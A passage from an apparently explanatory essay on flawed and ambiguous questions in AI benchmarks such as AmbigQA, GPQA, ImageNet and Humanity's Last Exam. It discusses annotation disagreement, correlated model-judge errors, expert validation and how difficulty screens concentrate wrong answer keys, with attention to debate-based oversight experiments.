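A large vote is still a limited test for ambiguity. The median annotator spent 10 to 13 seconds on an item and gave no reasons, so an even split could mean that the item has two good readings or that most people rushed past a difficulty. Large votes are also expensive for items longer than a couple of sentences. Nie and colleagues paid up to five cents a label, or $5 for a hundred. QuALITY's untimed validators earned about 73 cents a question, so using a hundred of them would cost about $73 per question.

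### Writing out every answer

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) took a more direct approach, using 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. In an earlier version of this dataset, annotators had agreed on the answer only 49.2% of the time, which might reflect poor work or questions with more than one answer. *AmbigQA* had annotators search Wikipedia, list every plausible answer they could find, and minimally edit the question for each one so that only that answer would be correct.

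For example, someone asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, and the annotators recorded 4 November 2001 for the London premiere and 16 November 2001 for the general release. Adding the number of cycles to the fatigue question is the same kind of edit as specifying the premiere or the general release.

More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had at least two answers. In a sample of 100 ambiguous questions, 39% had an unclear reference to an event, such as a wedding in a television series that had both an informal and a legal ceremony. Another 27% left a property unclear, such as whether a count of episodes includes specials, and 23% could refer to more than one person or thing. The questions were search queries, which people type quickly and without knowing the answer, so these rates don't carry over to exam questions or to questions about a story. Some of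 the distinctions are also finer than the searcher probably cared about.

The rewritten question makes this method useful for separating ambiguity from difficulty. An annotator who read the question differently can write a small, natural edit that makes their answer correct, while one who simply made a mistake will struggle to find such an edit. Anyone else can then check the edit.

Listing every valid answer is harder. When Min and colleagues compared the answer lists of two independent annotators, the F1 score, which combines the share of each list that also appears in the other, was 60.8 out of 100. Another annotator then reviewed both lists and corrected them where needed. On a sample of 50 reviewed questions, the reviewers' answers and Min and colleagues' own answers reached an F1 of 89.0. People seem to be much better at recognising a second valid answer than at thinking of one. This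 fits with the QuALITY readers who disagreed with the answer key but rated the question clear. It suggests asking validators whether a particular rival answer is defensible, rather than whether they notice any ambiguity.

### Asking annotators to judge their own labels

A list of answers shows which readings exist, but an annotator may have chosen one by accident. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to catch such accidents by having annotators review their own and each other's labels. Four annotators with training in computational linguistics labeled 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI and wrote a sentence to justify each label. They could give an item more than one label, and they produced 1,933 pairs of labels and explanations. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs without names and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label,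 which produced 7,732 judgments.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if all the annotators who chose it went on to reject their own explanations. If at least one of them stands by their explanation, the label remains as a legitimate reading. In one item, annotators had to judge whether a statement that a newspaper might charge as little as five or six cents for a preprinted insert implies that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, with an explanation that all four later rejected. Another chose contradiction because the text says five or six cents, "not $5", but later rejected this explanation, although two of the others accepted it. Only the neutral label remained, because the text gives no maximum price.

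Counting each label once per item, the annotators originally gave 878 labels and kept 749 after reviewing their own work, so about 15% were errors by this definition. Much of the disagreement was not due to carelessness, since the items still had 1.5 labels each on average. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the review. It reached 0.69 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept only the pairs that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, but that rise is partly automatic because the rule removes minority opinions. Persuasion may also have contributed to the rise to 0.50, because annotators saw their colleagues' explanations while reconsidering their own.

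Explanations seem to help find label errors more than a large number of annotators does. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used several methods to rank the 878 labels by how likely each was to be an error. Among the 100 labels that the ChaosNLI crowd had chosen least often, 35 were errors. When the ranking used the other annotators' verdicts on the explanations, the top 100 contained 47 errors. A random 100 would have contained about 15. However, the method can't catch a person who misreads an item the same way twice. It is also slow, since each annotator spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or nearly 20 minutes per item, and the items are only a few sentences long.

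Chew and colleagues used the same data to ask what happens when each annotator may have a personal truth. In their model, the label that annotator i intends for item j is

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

where μ_j is the shared interpretation and δ_ij is that person's lasting departure from it. Separate terms cover the item's difficulty, the annotator's general habits and momentary slips. The Dawid–Skene model has no δ_ij, so it has to count a personal reading as an error.

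The odds of an error, as measured against the consensus label, were about nine times higher on ambiguous items than on others. A large effect was to be expected, because Chew and colleagues had identified the ambiguous items from the annotations. When each annotator was measured against their own later judgment instead, the odds of an error were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Annotators who differed from the consensus on these items tended to stand by their original annotations. With only four annotators, this is suggestive at best. The model also has a single item-level term for difficulty and ambiguity, so it doesn't separate the two when they affect all annotators.

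### Nine model judges, about two votes

Researchers increasingly replace human annotators with panels of language models, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, all released in 2024 or 2025. The models labeled 1,000 MNLI items from ChaosNLI, and Kohli counted a label as wrong when it differed from the majority of the 100 human annotators.

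To express how far the models' errors overlapped, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1) φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If the errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and nine judges count as nine. The observed average was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. More judges of the same sort would hardly help, since the formula approaches 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many join the panel. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies.

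The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the panel scored about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if errors were independent. Combining the votes with the Dawid–Skene model gave 70.7%, slightly below the simple majority, which is unsurprising because the method assumes independent errors.

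Some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous questions. On an item that splits people 51 to 49, nine models that choose the less popular reading all count as wrong, which raises φ. But ambiguity can't be the main explanation, because the panel still carried only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that human panels carry 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes out of ten, depending on the dataset. Those panels were drawn at random from a large crowd, and a few colleagues with the same training might be less independent.

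The result is relevant to any study that uses models to decide whether a question or its answer key is flawed. *Theoria* used a four-member panel to re-examine the nine mismatches. If the members' errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, their four votes were equivalent to about 1.8 independent votes.

### Two experts with different doubts

Human experts are an alternative, but they can disagree about which claims can be checked. In *HERA*, Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that runs measurements on quantum devices and had a physicist grade the claims it made along the way. A second physicist graded 56 of these claims, which the researchers had divided into 212 statements. The physicists could grade each statement as correct, partly correct, wrong or unverifiable.

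The second expert ruled 51 statements unverifiable and the first expert 24, with only 8 in common. If they had picked those numbers of statements at random, about six would have overlapped. Cohen's kappa for the unverifiable label is about 0.07, even lower than in the 100-question example. The first expert graded 32 of the second expert's 51 as correct. Part of the gap may come from what each expert knew, because the first had measured the devices used in the blinded trial, while the second had seen none of the agent's notebooks.

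Both experts graded the remaining 145 statements and agreed on 94 of them (64.8%). Before the second expert began, the researchers had recorded a prediction of at least 70% agreement. Weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.38, where a disagreement between "correct" and "wrong" counts four times as much as one involving "partly correct".

The experts' notes help explain some of this disagreement better than the coefficient does. The first expert marked claims down for poor underlying data before considering the reasoning, while the second graded the reasoning and noted what caveat the agent should have added. On one claim about a curve fitted to poor data, the first expert ruled three statements wrong that the second ruled correct. They were answering different questions, and a clearer grading instruction might have removed much of that disagreement.

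An experimenter who discarded every statement the first expert found unverifiable would still have kept 43 that the second expert could not verify. An instruction about data quality would therefore not have settled which statements were checkable.

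## GPQA: expert validation of questions that lay readers cannot check

QuALITY's validators only needed to read carefully, because the story contains everything required to check the answer key. A judge who hasn't read the story could do so in an hour. Lay readers can't check a question about quantum mechanics this way, however much they read. Three of them may disagree because they are guessing, or agree because they all fell for the same distractor. Only someone trained in the field can tell whether the question itself is at fault.

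Bowman gives a related reason for moving beyond QuALITY in the 2023 slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Debate needed a test in which "smart, careful, well-resourced judges still need to rely on the debaters". David Rein and colleagues at New York University built GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) for this purpose. Its multiple-choice questions cover biology, chemistry and physics, and each has four options. Many depend on practical know-how that specialists rarely write down.

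### One writer, two experts and three outsiders

Someone with PhD-level training writes each question. An expert in the same field tries to answer it and comments on it, and the writer revises it. A second expert then answers the revised version. Finally, three people with training in other sciences try to answer it with full access to the web. Rein, in a later note on an NYU website, says they were offered large bonuses for correct answers and spent an average of more than 35 minutes per question. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives their accuracy as 34%, not far above the 25% that guessing would produce. An oversight experiment needs that low score because it shows that an intelligent judge with a search engine cannot answer the questions reliably without the protocol.

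Expert checks are expensive. Rein puts the cost of the dataset at about $120,000, with each expert check taking roughly 15 minutes at almost $100 an hour. That is about $25 per question for each expert, compared with about 73 cents for a QuALITY validator. So GPQA has two expert validators per question. If a question has two equally defensible answers, one of which is the key, two experts who choose between them at random will both match the key a quarter of the time. Three QuALITY validators choosing at random will also all agree a quarter of the time, because their own votes set the key and they can agree on either answer. With five validators, the chance that all agree falls to one in sixteen.

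Revising the question between the two expert checks lets the writer fix a fault that the first expert found, but the first expert's answer then applies to an earlier version of the question. The writer did not revise the question again after the second check, so any fault that only the second expert noticed remained.

*What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?* lists three versions of the dataset: an extended set of 546 questions, a main set of 448 and a Diamond set of 198. The extended set is not filtered for agreement or difficulty, the main set is an intermediate selection, and Diamond is the strictest. Diamond requires that both experts chose the keyed answer, or that one did and the other made what Rein calls a clear, demonstrable mistake. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from a company that evaluates models, adds a difficulty requirement that no more than one of the three outsiders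 answered correctly.

### What an expert's concession shows

On the extended set, experts chose the keyed answer 65% of the time. Taken alone, this figure would allow up to 35% of the questions to be faulty. However, the questions are hard, and two specialists in the same subfield may know different things, so some of the mismatches must be experts' mistakes on sound questions. Rein and colleagues read all the experts' comments and found that in 25% of the mismatches the expert had acknowledged or described a mistake of their own. Counting those answers as agreement gives

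65% + 0.25 × 35% ≈ 74%

An expert's concession explains why their answer differed from the keyed answer. An expert who writes "I forgot to convert the units" has found where their reasoning went wrong and confirmed that correcting it leads to the keyed answer. An expert who had found a second defensible answer would be more likely to object. Weber-Genzel and colleagues similarly counted a label as an error only if the people who had chosen it later rejected their own explanations.

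Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the 74% as expert accuracy after discounting flawed questions. On that reading, the remaining 26% would be experts' errors on sound questions, and a perfect expert could score 100%. But in Rein's account, the 26% are mismatches nobody has explained, and any of them could come from a flawed question.

The 74% is not a firm upper or lower bound. An expert who lacks the knowledge to answer a question may also be unable to see why their answer was wrong, and so concede nothing even though the question is sound. Other experts may concede too readily. The GPQA validator who wrote "I made a careless mistake, indeed" had already seen the question writer's answer, and it is easy to find a mistake in one's own work after a colleague with a PhD has supplied a different answer and an explanation. Weber-Genzel's annotators, by contrast, reviewed their explanations with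 no answer marked as correct.

Some evidence suggests that seeing a model's answer can sway an expert. For *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of datasets for oversight research, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had clinicians answer medical exam questions while reviewing a language model's long answer to each. After 149 questions, the researchers told them that the model did poorly on this set. One clinician, who answered all 319 questions, agreed with the model 69% of the time before the warning and 58% afterwards. That clinician's agreement with the answer key, which none of the clinicians had seen, rose from 46% to 58%. The nine other clinicians, who divided a second round of the same questions among themselves, showed no change. Their agreement with the key was 54% in both parts, so it is unlikely that the later questions were just easier. One case among ten clinicians is not enough to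 estimate how common such deference is, but it does happen among professionals who spend half an hour on a question.

Even if every expert concession in GPQA were deference, overall expert accuracy would only drop from 74% back to 65%. Deference matters more for the Diamond subset, where a single concession can validate a question that one expert got wrong.

### How two experts can agree on a flawed question

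One GPQA question concerns the depolarizing channel, a standard description of how noise scrambles a quantum state. Physicists write the channel as a set of Kraus operators, which together turn the original state into the noisy one. The question wrongly referred to the Kraus operators "of the given state", when they belong to the channel. According to Rein, one of the operators also had the wrong coefficient.

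The first expert answered the question incorrectly, conceded a careless mistake and added, "I liked the question a lot." Such a concession would count as evidence that a question is sound, but this question contained two errors. The second expert noticed the problem with the wording, but by then the single round of revision was over. After the dataset came out, a physicist told Rein that the keyed answer was still recognisable, because the options could be tested against properties that every quantum channel must have.

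This question is flawed but probably harmless, since experts can reach the intended answer anyway. But if a writer relies on a misconception common in the field, experts who share it will choose the keyed answer, and a wrong key will pass the two-expert rule. Rein accepts that experts can match the key for the wrong reasons and concludes that between 74% and 100% of the Diamond questions have an objectively correct answer. Rein guesses that such false matches are rare but says that nobody has measured them, and that doing so would require writers and validators to discuss each question together.

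The range can be narrowed a little with some assumptions. Let v be the share of sound questions among all those collected, and g the probability that an expert matches the key on a flawed one. Experts matched the key 65% of the time overall, so their accuracy on sound questions must be a = [0.65 − (1 − v)g] / v. If the two experts answer independently, the share of flawed questions among those that both answer "correctly" is

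(1 − v)g² / [(1 − v)g² + va²]

| Share of collected questions that are sound | Flawed share after both experts agree, if g = 25% | Flawed share after both experts agree, if g = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4% | 17% |
| 80% | 3% | 12% |
| 90% | 1% | 6% |

The rule works very well, even on a collection with many flawed questions, if experts can match a flawed key only by luck. It removes far fewer flawed questions if experts match the flawed key half the time because the error is easy to make. The share of flawed questions that remain could be higher in Diamond, which also admits a question when one expert matches the key and the other concedes a mistake.

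### Whether the mistakes matter

Rein wrote the note in reply to people on Twitter who had found an error in one question and doubted the whole benchmark. Rein expects many more errors but argues that the benchmark is still useful, because flawed questions only reduce the usable range at the top of the scale. If experts agree on 74% of the questions, a researcher can treat 74% as the ceiling and interpret scores below it as usual. This assumes that a model learns to answer the sound questions before it learns to match the answer keys of the flawed ones. Above the ceiling, a higher score increasingly means that the model is better at predicting question writers' mistakes, which Rein considers an interesting skill in itself. Rein also argues that measuring what the researcher cares about matters more than having an error-free answer key. Questions scraped from the internet might have higher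 expert agreement and still measure the wrong thing.

This is convincing for comparing the scientific knowledge of two models. A model that scores 60% has more of that knowledge than one that scores 40%, even if a tenth of the questions are faulty.

It is less convincing for oversight. Flawed questions affect the score at every level, because a judge in a debate doesn't work up from sound questions to flawed ones. Oversight researchers also care most about the verdicts marked wrong, and flawed questions are concentrated there. Suppose a dataset has 200 two-option questions, ten of them with the wrong option marked as correct, and a protocol leads the judge to the true answer 95% of the time. The experimenters will mark about 19 verdicts wrong, and half of those will be correct verdicts on miskeyed questions. The score of 90.5% is only 4.5 points too low, but the honest debater will have won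 about half of the 19 debates that a researcher would study to find out how dishonest debaters win.

It is also a mistake to reward debaters for the skill that matters most above the ceiling, for the same reason as with the fatigue question.

### Models at 95%

In 2023, Bowman reported that GPT-4 with web search scored 39% on GPQA, and thought that full demonstrations of debate on the dataset would have to wait for better models. Better models came quickly, and in September 2024 OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced that o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had outscored PhD experts recruited by the company on the Diamond questions. o1 scored 77.3% with a single attempt per question. The experts scored just under 70%, according to press coverage quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

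By September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score in Vals AI's results, 95.45%, and the company had stopped running new models on the benchmark. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a similar page from another testing company, Artificial Analysis, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the leading models miss about seven to nine, and the differences between their scores mean little. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran one model with various prompts and settings and got averages from 74% to 80%, which were not statistically distinguishable on so few questions.

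The experts' 65% accuracy comes from the extended set, although people often compare these scores with it and Artificial Analysis presents it as experts' accuracy on Diamond. The original experts' accuracy on Diamond would be close to 100%, but only because Rein and colleagues chose questions that those experts had answered correctly. OpenAI's recruits are a better comparison because nobody chose the questions based on their answers. Their answers matched the key on about 70% of questions, which means either that many Diamond keys are wrong or that experts often get sound questions wrong.

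The models' scores make the first explanation unlikely. If 26% of Diamond questions were flawed, a model scoring 95.45% would have to match the answer key on at least 83% of the flawed ones. That could happen if the writers' errors were very predictable, or if the model had been trained on the published questions and answers. If the model matched the key on only a quarter of the flawed questions, at most about 6% of all questions could be flawed.

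A direct check by experts gives a similar figure. For a version of Diamond with worked solutions, Recchia and colleagues hired 20 specialists, 17 of them with PhDs, to review each question along with a step-by-step solution based on the question writer's explanation. They set aside seven of the 198 questions (3.5%) because the specialists disagreed with the writers. For several of these, one of the original GPQA validators had also doubted the answer. The 3.5% is probably an underestimate, because the specialists read an argument for the keyed answer before giving their opinion. But the specialists had to study each question closely, because they also checked a deliberately wrong solution drafted by a language model, which they revised in 165 cases.

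These results suggest that a few percent of Diamond questions are contested, far fewer than the 26% that Rein's lower bound allows. Most of the 30-point gap for OpenAI's recruits probably came from their own errors. When an expert disagrees with a Diamond key, the expert is now more likely to be wrong than the key.

### When the strongest models disagree with the key

The few questions that leading models still miss are the ones where the key most needs checking, and the people who would check it are less accurate than the models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for such questions using the answers of 114 models. Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing that relates a person's ability to their chance of answering each question correctly. In the version used here, the probability that a model with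 ability θ matches the key is

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and c and d are the probabilities at very low and very high ability. On a hard question with a correct key, d should be close to 1, because a strong enough model will get it right. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged it if the second fit was better. A flag means that models move away from the key as they become more capable.

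Another language model, GPT-5.4, weighed the arguments on both sides and judged that 81% of the flagged questions across seven benchmarks had a wrong key or no single best answer, against 3% of the others. For GPQA, Land and Bikel instead treated every key as correct, because people without the relevant expertise cannot reliably judge the disputes. The method flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions in the analysis, and under this assumption all six count as false alarms.

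Land and Bikel suggest that strong models chose distractors that the question writers had designed to fool non-experts. That is possible, but such distractors should mainly attract weak models, and on these questions the weak models answered almost at random while the strong ones converged on the same wrong option. Some of the six questions look ambiguous even to an outsider. One asks what to do before using a computer to predict how a newly discovered molecule binds to its target, when the molecule can exist in several forms. The answer in the key is to run laboratory tests to find the most promising forms, while the strong models chose to analyse all the forms and prioritise them by their chemical properties. Another asks which of four data problems are the most common sources of hard-to-spot errors in genomics. The key lists two of them, the strong models chose the same two plus a third,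 and the right answer could well vary between laboratories. A third question asks for the ratio of silicon atoms in the atmospheres of two stars. The key gives about 12.6 and the strong models give about 3.9. At least one of these answers is wrong, and an astronomer with the full question should be able to find the mistake.

### What can replace the expert's answer

Diamond's answer keys are still as accurate as they were in 2023, even if a model has since overtaken the experts who checked them. But asking an expert has become a weaker way to settle new disputes. Leike (2024), who had worked on this problem at OpenAI, makes the same point about sandwiching in general in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saying that it will eventually run out of experts.

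Experts can still check reasoning that they could not have produced. Recchia's specialists had to follow a written derivation, which is easier than finding one. For 143 of the 191 questions they kept, they were confident that the derivation contained no errors. To limit deference, a researcher could show an expert one derivation for the key and one for the rival answer without revealing which is which. This would probably settle the silicon question in minutes. However, an expert who chooses between two model-written arguments is acting as the judge in a debate. Researchers who validated keys this way would be assuming part of what they want to test, namely that the better-supported answer usually wins.

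Language models can also help find faulty questions. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a procedure in which a model reads each question with its answer key and some sample responses, marks the question as valid or invalid, and passes its verdict to human experts, who make the final decision. This saves the experts time. On benchmarks where leading models score almost perfectly, the procedure can effectively identify ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys.

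Some tasks have answers that can be checked without an expert's opinion. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), which calls GPQA "clearly saturated", recommends open mathematical problems whose solutions a program can verify, and optimisation tasks in which any improvement is measurable. These remain usable however capable models become. They suit debate less well, because a judge who can run the program does not need the debaters, although an experimenter can withhold the program. They also leave out questions of judgment, such as which preparatory step matters most before a binding prediction.

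Leike favours deliberately inserting a flaw into an answer. The researcher may not know how good the original was, but the altered version is almost certainly worse, so the researcher can label the pair reliably without solving the problem. But planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. Leike describes an OpenAI project in which a model trained to find bugs that people had planted in code became much better at finding such bugs. When people used the model to judge programs whose bugs had not been planted, their accuracy rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance.

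## Why hard subsets collect bad questions, and what audits have found

Most dataset makers make a task hard by trying out many questions on people or models and keeping the ones they get wrong, rather than by planting flaws. GPQA Diamond keeps questions that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly, QuALITY's HARD subset keeps those that most timed readers missed, and *Humanity's Last Exam* accepted a question only if leading models had failed it. But a good answer also counts as a failure when the answer key is wrong, so selecting questions by failure brings in a disproportionate share of contested ones.

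### How failure concentrates contested questions

Let b be the share of contested questions in a dataset, f_c the rate at which a system fails them, and f_s the rate at which it fails sound ones. Bayes' theorem gives the share of contested questions among the system's failures:

b·f_c / [b·f_c + (1 − b)·f_s]

Suppose 5% of 1,000 questions are contested, and a system fails 90% of those and 30% of the rest. It will fail 45 contested questions and 285 sound ones, so about 14% of its failures are on contested questions. Now suppose the system improves until it fails only 5% of the sound questions. Its failures on sound questions drop to about 48, but the 45 failures on contested questions remain and now make up 49% of all its failures.

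The failure rate on contested questions depends on what is wrong with them. A capable system will nearly always fail a question whose answer key is wrong, but when two answers are equally defensible, it will match the key about half the time. The table compares the two cases, with 5% of the questions contested in each.

| Failure rate on sound questions | Contested share of failures, wrong keys (90% failed) | Contested share of failures, toss-ups (50% failed) |
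|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 8% |
| 10% | 32% | 21% |
| 5% | 49% | 34% |
| 1% | 83% | 72% |

An ambiguous question can also produce the same results as a wrong answer key. If all the models have learned the one-million-cycle convention, they will all fail the fatigue question every time.

As an oversight protocol improves, then, a larger share of its remaining failures comes from contested questions rather than flaws in the protocol. Selecting only questions that several systems fail has a similar effect. With the first set of rates and three systems that err independently, contested questions would make up 59% of those that all three fail. Kohli found that real models make many of the same mistakes, so the actual share should rise more slowly.

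### Images that 66 classifiers get wrong

Measuring the effect requires a collection in which people have checked every label, including those that matched the models' answers. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with one label each. Two teams have relabeled the 50,000 images in its validation set, and 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to the more recent relabeling.

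Guo then applied increasingly strict failure screens. One common classifier misses a quarter of the images, and 28% of those have a wrong label. Keeping only the images that all 66 classifiers miss leaves 1,892, of which 61% have a wrong label, not counting a few that the relabelers were unsure about. By the older relabeling, the figure is 69%. The two relabelings disagree about whether the original label was right on 14% of images, so the exact figures are uncertain, but in both, the share of wrong labels rises steeply as the screen gets stricter.

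Guo summarises the effect in a formula:

θ = π·c / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, θ is their share among the images the screen keeps, f is the share of all images it keeps, and c is the share of wrongly labeled images it keeps. The strictest screen kept about 21% of the wrongly labeled images but only 1.6% of the correctly labeled ones.

The formula also limits how much a screen can raise the share of wrong labels. Since c can't exceed 1, a screen that keeps half of a collection can at most double that share. QuALITY's HARD subset is about half of the dataset, so its difficulty screen could not have caused the kind of concentration that Guo found.

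A benchmark builder would not want most of the images left after the strictest screen. Besides the 61% with wrong labels, 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, so a different label would also have been defensible. Only 11% were correctly labeled pictures of a single object that no classifier could identify. Guo saw a similar pattern in questions about pictures, each answered by ten people. On 19% of all questions, fewer than half of the ten had given the official answer. Among the questions that six models all failed, that share was 66%.

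ImageNet-Hard used such a screen, keeping images that a model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. About half of the images come from ImageNet, and Guo found that 32% of these have no correct label among the accepted answers. For the other half, which includes sketches and photographs of objects in odd positions, one volunteer labeled a sample without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer could decide on 143 images and found 41% of them mislabeled. Guo estimates that about 36% of the whole benchmark is mislabeled. One volunteer is weak evidence, and some of the labels counted as wrong may belong to objects that are merely unrecognizable. However, on test images with known answers, the volunteer missed 4 of 14 wrong labels and never rejected a correct one, which suggests that 41% is too low.

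ImageNet-A is a counterexample. It also consists of images that classifiers got wrong, but only about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. After the screen, people picked out clear pictures of single objects. The classifiers could also choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes, and Guo found that this restriction makes a screen look strict without making it collect more errors. AdVQA, a set of questions about pictures, includes questions that fooled models but excludes those that annotators judged invalid. It has fewer disputed answers than the set Guo compared it with.

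A careful human check can apparently undo much of the harm. QuALITY and GPQA both add such a check to their difficulty screens. Humanity's Last Exam had a lighter check, because reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

### Checking Humanity's Last Exam item by item

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made about 70,000 attempts to stump the models, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. If we treat each attempt as a separate question and assume that the models failed every question with a wrong answer key, an initial error rate of 3% would have risen to 16% among the questions sent to review. The organisers estimate that experts disagree with the answer on 15.4% of the public questions. The match is only suggestive, since writers could revise a question and try again. But revision probably made the problem worse, because a writer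 with a correct key may have to rework a question several times before the models fail it, while a writer with a wrong key can succeed on the first try.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 2,500 public questions, dividing each into the problem, the final answer and the rationale (the worked reasoning behind the answer). In the first stage, outside specialists judged each part, several models attempted the question eight times, and in-house experts weighed both kinds of evidence. An item passed only if there was positive reason to think that both the problem and the answer were sound. This left 668 verified items.

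The second stage dealt with items that seemed flawed but fixable. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs, models suggested others, and in-house experts chose or combined them. Each repair had to preserve what the question was meant to test and change as little as possible. The experts certified 1,143 revised items and classified the remaining 689 as uncertain.

Zhai and colleagues sorted the defects into 19 categories, five for the problem, ten for the rationale and four for the answer. A problem can have ambiguous wording, a false premise, missing information, an invalid theoretical basis or garbled notation. An answer can be incorrect, incomplete, too vague to verify or badly formatted. These categories are more useful than a single error rate because they separate ambiguous questions from wrong answer keys. In every subject, most of the defective answers were plainly incorrect,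 from around 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine.

The figure of 1,832 out of 2,500 overstates the number of bad questions, because some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the rationale, which doesn't affect a model's score. The reported scores allow an estimate of how many. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on the full set and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the items whose problem or answer had changed. Unchanged items contribute nothing to the rise, so dividing the first gain by the second gives the share of the full set whose problem or answer changed, about 26%. The calculation gives nearly the same figure for most of the other models. Revised items make up 46% of the dataset, so roughly two in five revisions seem to have affected only the rationale.

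The same numbers show the selection effect. The changed items were 26% of the test but about a third of GPT-5.2's original failures. The difference was small because the model also failed most of the other questions. A stronger model would have failed fewer of those, so the changed items would have made up a larger share of its failures.

The models also did surprisingly well on the repaired items. xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 43% on them, compared with about 24% on the unchanged items, as inferred from its overall score. The original screen, which selected questions that models failed, may explain part of the gap. Sound questions had to be hard to get through, but an easy question could get through if its key was wrong, and it became easy again once someone corrected the key. The unchanged items also include the uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong keys. The new keys may also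 lean towards answers that models tend to give, since models attempted the questions, proposed repairs and audited the results. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' output as supporting evidence and left the decisions to experts, but we can't tell from the scores alone how independent those decisions were.

### The value of an uncertain class

An auditor who must call every question either valid or invalid will sometimes have to guess, and nobody can later tell the guesses from the verified answers. Zhai and colleagues called an item uncertain if settling it would require unusual assumptions, an authoritative outside source, agreement the experts had not reached, or knowledge they did not have. They published these items, each labeled with the source of the uncertainty and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

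A researcher testing debate could put the uncertain items in a separate condition. If a protocol works on the settled questions and fails mostly on the uncertain ones, there is little reason to look for clever deception behind the failures. A developer could also leave the uncertain items out when training debaters. The items remain public, so a specialist can still move them into another class.

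However, a question marked "uncertain" isn't necessarily ambiguous. The second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually settle what is correct. Among the items left out of the verified set, Zhai and colleagues found fewer than three in ten engineering and humanities problem statements valid, but they left most of the rest undecided and called very few invalid. Many of the undecided questions may be good. Dropping them all would make the dataset cleaner but remove much of its humanities content, where questions of judgment are more common.

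Physics was also difficult for the auditors. Of the physics problem statements they had not verified, they judged 30% valid and left about two-thirds uncertain. A later audit brought in the specialists these questions needed.

### Physicists review the answers marked wrong

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues recruited faculty members and graduate researchers, most of them from Yale, to audit six physics benchmarks. For four of these, the reviewers examined the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run. They first recorded a benchmark error if the problem was not well posed or the reference answer was wrong. Otherwise, they recorded a grader error if the model's answer was right and a model error if it was wrong.

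| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |

The first three benchmarks draw mostly on published exercises and exams. Reviewers attributed 148 of the 152 failures on them to something other than the model. Of these, 91 were grader errors, many from programs that failed to recognise an equivalent formula. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6·P/18, which is the same quantity. Multiple-choice experiments mostly avoid such errors, so the other 57 failures, which came from errors in the benchmarks, are the better guide to what might happen in a debate.

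HLE-Physics, the physics portion of Humanity's Last Exam, looks much worse. Reviewers blamed the question or its answer key for 86 of 98 failures. The model may still have been wrong in some of those 86 cases, because any case where a reviewer found a defect counted as a benchmark error, whether or not the model had also made a mistake.

Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 questions and tested the model again on the other 116. Its average over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is equivalent to about 95.5 correct answers. If all of those had come from the 116 remaining questions, the model would have scored 82% on them. Removing the failed questions could therefore explain the whole increase even if every one of them had been sound, so the rise is not separate evidence that they were bad. The result depends entirely on whether the reviewers classified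 them correctly.

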